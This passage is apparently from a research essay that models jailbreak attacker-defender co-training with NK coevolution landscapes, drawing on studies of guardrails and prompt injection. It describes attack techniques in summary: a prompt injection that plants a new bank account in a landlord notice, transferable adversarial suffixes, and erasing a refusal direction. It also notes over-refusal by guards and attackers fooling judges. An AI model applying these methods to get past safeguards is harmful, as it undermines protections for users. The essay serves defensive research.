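The higher K is, the more contributions a single change redraws, and the less a neighbour's score resembles the agent's own. If each trait's partners are a random selection, Altenberg gives the correlation between the scores of configurations that differ in d traits as

$$\rho(d)=\Big(1-\frac{d}{N}\Big)\Big(1-\frac{K}{N-1}\Big)^{d}$$

For immediate neighbours, this simplifies to 1 − (K + 1)/N. With 24 traits, the correlation is 0.88 at K = 2, 0.63 at K = 8 and zero at K = 23.

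To apply this to jailbreaks, a researcher could take a prompt, repeatedly change one trait at random, and score each version against the same frozen defender. *Measuring the Evolvability Landscape to study Neutrality* (2007) describes the usual summary of such a walk, the correlation length −1/ln ρ(1). With N = 24 traits, it is about 7.5 steps at K = 2 and 2.1 steps at K = 8. The researcher can estimate (K + 1)/N from the walk, but has to assume a number of traits to get K.

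There appears to be no published measurement of this kind for jailbreak prompts, but there is one for ordinary prompts. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, collected the prompts that automated searches had kept while working on three tasks. They used a model that places texts with similar meanings close together, and computed how much accuracy differs between prompts a distance d apart:

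$$\gamma(d)=\frac{1}{2|P_d|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P_d}(a_i-a_j)^2$$

P_d is the set of pairs of prompts about d apart, and a_i is the accuracy of prompt i. On a rugged landscape, γ levels off at a short distance. Zhu and colleagues fitted a curve to γ for each task and derived the correlation from that curve.

| Task | Prompts | Correlation at distance 0.1 | Correlation at distance 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
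| Translating descriptions of financial formulas into code | 85 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Carrying out tasks in everyday apps | 58 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Labelling items in financial texts | 96 | 0.86 | 0.64 |

Two of the landscapes are rugged, and the third stays correlated over almost four times the distance. Converting these figures to K requires assuming how far a single edit moves a prompt. If that distance is 0.05 and a prompt has 24 traits, K is about 5 for the formula task and just under 1 for the labelling task. The real landscapes may be rougher, because the sample leaves out the prompts that the searches rejected. Different search methods worked best on the two rugged tasks, so ruggedness alone did not determine the best method.

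### Estimating coupling

Coupling should be visible in a table of scores for every saved attacker against every saved defender. In the coupled model, when the defender changes one trait, the correlation between many attackers' scores before and after the change is about 1 − C/N. With N = 24 traits, that is 0.96 at C = 1, 0.67 at C = 8 and 0.17 at C = 20.

Several groups have made such tables. Man and colleagues saved every version of the attacker and the guardrail over four rounds of updates to each. *CoER* (2026), a study of prompt injection, has a six-by-six table of success rates from tests with frozen attackers. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests successive versions of a guard model against attackers from different stages of the same run.

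These tables reflect both coupling and general skill. In FORK, the success rate averaged over all saved attackers fell from 51.0% against the first guardrail to 36.5% and 32.7% against the next two. A drop that affects all attackers equally leaves their ranking unchanged, so it gives no new advantage to switching attackers. Coupling appears as a change in the ranking, which occurred here because no attacker was the best against every guardrail. The 1991 model has no counterpart to the general drop, because every move by an opponent brings in random numbers with the same average.

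A table of saved versions is also a small sample. It covers only the few attackers the run produced, all from one lineage, whereas C concerns every single change an attacker could make. To estimate C more closely, one could try the same list of edits on one attacker against two successive defenders and count how many edits switch between helping and harming.

### Attacks and refusals have shared structure

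In an NK table, knowing how one combination of interacting traits scores doesn't help predict the score of another. Jailbreaks are much more orderly. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues optimised strings of characters against open models and found that the same strings also worked on commercial chatbots. The attackers that Pahwa and colleagues trained also improved against a guard that was not used in their training. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues traced refusal in 13 open chat models to a single direction in each model's internal activity. Erasing this direction stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

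Defences can also carry over to attacks and tasks that weren't in training. During Qi and colleagues' run, the success rate of attack families that the guard had never trained on fell from 54% to 26%. Man and colleagues wrote 65 pairs of training tasks, each with a harmful and a harmless goal in the same setting. The resulting rules cut attack success from 70.6% to 9.1% on a test with unfamiliar tasks and environments. But protection didn't spread when CHASE's defender trained on a single family of attacks.

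Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*, come close to mapping a defender's landscape in NK terms. A defender's training data could include or exclude each of ten categories of attack, giving 1,024 combinations. They trained versions of a Qwen2.5 model on a sample of these combinations and measured how robust each version became. A small predictor trained on 50 of the results explained 78% of the variation in the others, and one trained on 150 explained 83%. On a fully random landscape, results for some combinations would not help predict the rest.

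The attacks did interact, though. In a separate test on a Ministral model, Zhou and colleagues put example attacks in the defender's prompt instead of training it on them. Resisting attacks counted for 80% of the defender's score, and answering harmless questions counted for 20%.

| How the attacks were chosen | Score with two | Score with four |
|---|---|---|
| At random (average of five draws) | 0.62 | 0.53 |
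| Highest success rate | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| Most useful on their own | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Best combination found | 0.85 | 0.94 |

The two attacks that were most useful on their own did worse together than an average random pair. At K = 0, they would have been the best pair. The defender's landscape therefore seems to lie between K = 0 and a fully random landscape, with interactions that are regular enough to predict.

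*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) finds a similar pattern for ordinary prompts, where the effect of an edit depends on the task, but in a consistent way. Adding meta-instructions was associated with worse results in mathematics, and adding constraints for clarity was associated with worse results in logic. These are correlations from past optimisation runs, so the edits may not have caused the differences.

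Random tables are easier to defend as a model of how the two sides' interests relate. Zhou and colleagues ranked the ten attacks by how often they succeeded against an undefended Llama model and by how useful they were for the defender to learn from, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.215. Role-play never succeeded but was the second most useful. Optimised suffixes succeeded most often, 62% of the time, but ranked seventh in usefulness. An attack's success is thus a poor guide to how much the defender will learn from it, although ten attacks are too few to distinguish a weak correlation from none.

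Shared structure makes landscapes smoother, and in the coupled model, pairs on smoother landscapes take longer to settle. Shared structure also makes an arms race more likely than a cycle, because a fix that covers a whole family of attacks can stay in place when the next attack arrives. If there are only a few distinct weaknesses, the defender may eventually fix them all, which would end the arms race.

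### Traits have many values and change together

NK traits have only two states, whereas a token can take tens of thousands of values. Bull's *Nonbinary Representations in the NK and NKCS Models* tests how much this matters by allowing each trait up to 16 values. Single agents reached about the same fitness as with two values, but their walks to a peak grew longer roughly in proportion to the number of values. Coupled pairs with four values per trait behaved much like those with two.

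Bull measured fitness and not whether the pairs had settled, and larger alphabets should make settling harder. If a trait has A values, an agent with N traits has N(A − 1) neighbours instead of N. On fully random landscapes with independent payoffs, the share of joint states that are local equilibria is then

$$\frac{1}{\big(N(A-1)+1\big)^2}$$

With 24 traits per agent and independent payoffs, on average one joint state in 625 is a local equilibrium if each trait has two possible values, one in 5,329 if it has four, and one in 130,321 if it has sixteen. If the agents' payoffs are exactly opposed, going from two values to four cuts the expected number of local equilibria from 0.18 to about 4 × 10^(−16).

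The number of traits is not fixed either. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, one search method kept adding rules to its prompts for the labelling task, which grew to about 12,000 tokens, while prompts from the other two methods levelled off near 3,000. On the app tasks, the same method's final prompts were only about 1,500 tokens long. FORK's rule libraries start empty, so every rule adds a trait.

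Language models also rarely change one trait at a time. A single training step adjusts many or all of a model's weights, which can alter its replies to many kinds of prompt. Altenberg points out that changing the set of permitted moves in effect defines a new landscape, so a peak for single-trait changes may not be a peak for training steps. In another paper, *On Coevolution*, Bull simulated partners that change several traits per move. With 100 traits and C above 1, an agent's fitness typically fell as its partner changed more traits per move, whatever the value of K.

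There may also be few isolated peaks where a network's weights can get stuck. In 2018, groups led by Timur Garipov and Felix Draxler found curved paths between separately trained image classifiers along which performance hardly dropped. By contrast, Chen and Tang proved that no path of near-best configurations connects the best regions of the most rugged NK landscapes. If a defender can adjust its weights without first getting worse, it will seldom stop changing just because every small change is harmful.

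The NK model fits better when developers edit a short list of written rules or choose among known attack components. When prompts are made of tokens and defenders are made of weights, most of these differences make the attacker and defender more likely to keep changing. The main exception is that weights can take intermediate values, such as zero, where the linear classifier game has its equilibrium.

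### The two sides have different jobs

An attacker that can try again needs only one success, so the defender must block every attempt. Man and colleagues' main test gives the attacker five attempts at each task and counts the task as lost if any attempt succeeds. Averaged over three AI agents, their guardrail cut the share of tasks lost from 78.4% to 14.1%. If every task were equally vulnerable, a success rate of 3% per attempt would produce that 14.1%.

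The defender must also remain useful, so Man and colleagues score each guardrail on harmless tasks as well. Qi and colleagues' guard normally passed 80% of a set of harmless but suspicious-looking requests. It passed 59% when the only harmless requests in its training were undisguised, and 25% when its training included no harmless requests. The guard caught more harmful prompts in both cases, so a developer who measured only that would have thought it had improved.

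The weight given to usefulness determines whether refusing everything is a good strategy for the defender. In Zhou and colleagues' scoring for the Ministral test, a defender that refused everything would get 0.80, well above the average for random sets of attacks but below the 0.94 of the best set. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) weighs jailbreak resistance against unnecessary refusals, but it measures only whether the model refused, not how good its answers were, so a defender could do well on such a test by giving poor answers.

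A useful defender may also have to explain its decisions, which gives the attacker information. In one example from Man and colleagues, a user asks an AI agent to update a rent payment after reading a notice from the landlord. An attacker has added a new bank account to the notice, and the guardrail blocks the payment. If the guardrail explains that a new recipient must appear in two records, the attacker can forge a second record. If it gives no reason, the agent may abandon the rent update. The table compares three policies for one combination of agent and guardrail.

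| Guardrail's message after a rejection | Attack success | User's task completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Explanation, without learned rules | 39.3% | 60.1% |
| Explanation, with co-trained rules | 31.1% | 68.4% |

NK agents learn about a move only by trying it, while a jailbreaker can use the defender's replies to choose its next move.

The coupled model can represent some of these differences. Newman and Palmer note that N, K and the number of neighbours can vary between species. In *On Coevolution*, Bull changes one partner at a time and records the other agent's fitness after 20,000 generations, giving typical results for agents with 100 traits and C above 1.

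| Change to the partner | Effect on the other agent's fitness |
|---|---|
| More rugged landscape | Higher |
| More dependent on the other agent's traits | Lower, mainly when the other agent's K is low |
| More traits changed per move | Lower |
| More moves per generation | Lower |

With 20 traits, many of these effects weakened or disappeared. Network size had a less consistent effect, though *Coevolving Boolean and Multi-Valued Regulatory Networks* reports that when coupling was strong, agents controlled by sparsely connected networks benefited from a partner with a larger network.

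Speed may be the most relevant difference for jailbreaking. An attacker can revise a prompt in minutes, while retraining and testing a defender takes far longer. In Bull's simulations, the slower agent's fitness dropped sharply as its partner's relative speed increased. But the payoffs in these simulations are independent, so the results don't directly show what happens when one side's gain is the other's loss.

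These asymmetries have opposite effects on convergence. The defender has to stay useful, so it cannot end the contest by refusing every request. But a large imbalance in the number of available moves can create local equilibria even in a zero-sum game, and these favour the side with more moves, which in jailbreaking is probably the attacker.

### The landscape itself changes

The tables in the NK model never change, so agents that return to an earlier joint state get the same scores as before. A retrained language model may recover an old behaviour with different weights, and it may lose behaviours that nobody meant to change.

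Man and colleagues tested one cause of such forgetting. They normally choose each round's opponents from all saved versions, favoring those that expose current weaknesses. When they trained only against the latest version, attacks succeeded 36.2% of the time instead of 31.1%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so part of the gap may be due to chance. Qi and colleagues start each guard from the previous version's weights, and their later guards resisted earlier attackers better than the earlier guards did. Co-training therefore does not always cause forgetting, and the risk depends on the training method.

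The contest also changes as the attacker gains new abilities. The attacker in DARWIN keeps adding strategies, some from public sources, so its number of traits grows. This growth made the guard stronger. The table gives the average share of harmful prompts that the guard caught across nine test sets.

| What the guard trained against | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| A fixed set of attacks | 89.6% |
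| A fixed attacker with 100 strategies | 90.3% |
| A fixed attacker with 200 strategies | 92.5% |
| A growing attacker that ignored the guard's responses as it grew | 91.7% |
| A growing attacker that responded to the guard | 95.0% |

Developers also replace the models themselves. Man and colleagues moved their finished rules to different guardrail models without further training. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent, attacks succeeded 66.3% of the time without a guardrail, and 6.3%, 12.1% or 19.5% of the time with the same rules, depending on which model applied them. Most of the protection remained after the switch, but the threefold range shows that the rules' effectiveness depends on the guardrail model.

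Training data can go out of date in the same way. *Consistency Training* builds its data from requests that the current model refuses when they are plain but answers when they are disguised. This procedure produced 830 to 1,330 examples, depending on how readily the starting model refused. The paper also tests training a model on its predecessor's replies, such as training Gemma 3 on replies from Gemma 2.

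Models can learn without retraining, as when an attacker revises its prompt within a conversation. *On the Baldwin Effect under Coevolution* (Bull, 2020) adds a similar kind of learning to the coupled model. After changing one trait, an agent temporarily tries a few further changes, and its score is the average of its fitness with and without them. If that average beats its old score, the agent keeps the first change and discards the rest. For a single agent, such learning can smooth a rugged landscape. For one member of a coupled pair with 20 traits each, it helped when K was greater than C. With 100 traits, it usually made no difference or lowered fitness. Extra trial and error therefore does not reliably stabilize a coupled pair.

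A fixed landscape is a reasonable approximation over a short training run, when new strategies and new models arrive slowly compared with training steps. It is much less plausible over months of deployment. An attacker and defender that have settled may not stay settled after one of the models changes, so assuming a fixed landscape makes lasting convergence look more likely than it is.

### Scores contain errors

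Agents in the NK model measure their fitness exactly, but the judge models that score jailbreaks make mistakes. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) compares four judges with human labels and notes that a judge's reliability depends on the requests, the target model's response style and the kinds of output the attack produces. The last dependence is a particular problem for co-training, because the attacker keeps changing the outputs that the judge has to assess. Scores from inside a model are not necessarily more reliable, since *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) reports that internal harmfulness scores rank successful jailbreaks the wrong way round.

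The same paper describes an ordinary software error with a similar effect. The full run reused saved results from a small trial run after checking only how many there were, so some scores were attached to the wrong requests. Correcting the error changed five rows of the paper's results on strong attacks.

Even an unbiased score can mislead an agent that keeps every apparent improvement. Suppose an attacker's current prompt succeeds half the time and an edited version succeeds 45% of the time. If the attacker tests each on a separate sample of 100 requests, the worse prompt will look better about 24% of the time. An attacker at a true peak with 24 neighbouring prompts that each succeed 45% of the time would see about six false improvements if it tested them all. Random errors can therefore keep an attacker and defender changing after they have reached a local equilibrium.

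Zhu and colleagues measured how far this effect can inflate apparent progress. They ran eight rounds of prompt changes on a mental-health chatbot, with the aim of getting more users to return the next day. In each round they tested up to three new prompts and adopted the one with the largest measured gain, if there was one. Multiplying the measured gains together gave a total improvement of 29.4%. But the winner of each round was partly the prompt with the luckiest measurement, so they shrank each result towards the average:

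$$\hat\theta=\mu+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\,(y-\mu)$$

Here y is the measured gain and s is its standard error. The average gain across all candidates, μ, was 1.02%, and the spread of the true gains, τ, was 1.88 percentage points. The first winning prompt had a measured gain of 5.91% with a standard error of 5 points, so its estimated true gain was 1.63%. After this correction, the total improvement was 13.2%, less than half the uncorrected figure. A jailbreak run that reports the best score from each round can have the same bias.

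Pass-or-fail scores can also stop an attacker from improving too early. Training stalled for Pahwa and colleagues' jailbreak attacker because nearly all its attempts received the same failing score. After it had learned from examples, 41% of its attempts passed. An NK landscape has no such flat regions of equal scores. An attacker that has learned to fool its judge may also stop at a high score without producing a working jailbreak.

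The assumption of exact scores is most realistic when a program can check the outcome. Man and colleagues' verifier checks whether the harmful action took effect, without relying on claims in the attacker's or agent's output. Ordinary jailbreaking produces written answers, which a program can't check this way, so scoring errors are harder to avoid.

The table gives the direction in which each premise's failure seems to push, other things being equal.

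| Premise | Evidence against it | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions are random and unrelated | Attacks and defences carry over to new cases; Zhou and colleagues could predict most of the variation between training sets | Towards movement, but more as an arms race than a cycle |
| Traits are binary, fixed in number and changed one at a time | Tokens have many values; prompts and rule libraries grow; training steps alter many behaviours at once | Mostly towards movement, though intermediate values can allow settling |
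| The players are alike | The attacker needs one success; the defender must stay useful, as the ablations by Qi and colleagues show | Both ways: refusing everything is not an option, but unequal moves can create equilibria that favour the attacker |
| The landscape stays fixed | Man and colleagues found signs of forgetting; attackers gain strategies; developers replace models | Towards movement |
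| Agents read their fitness without error | Judges disagree with people; chance more than doubled the apparent gain measured by Zhu and colleagues | Towards movement from random errors; towards false settling from pass-or-fail scores and fooled judges |
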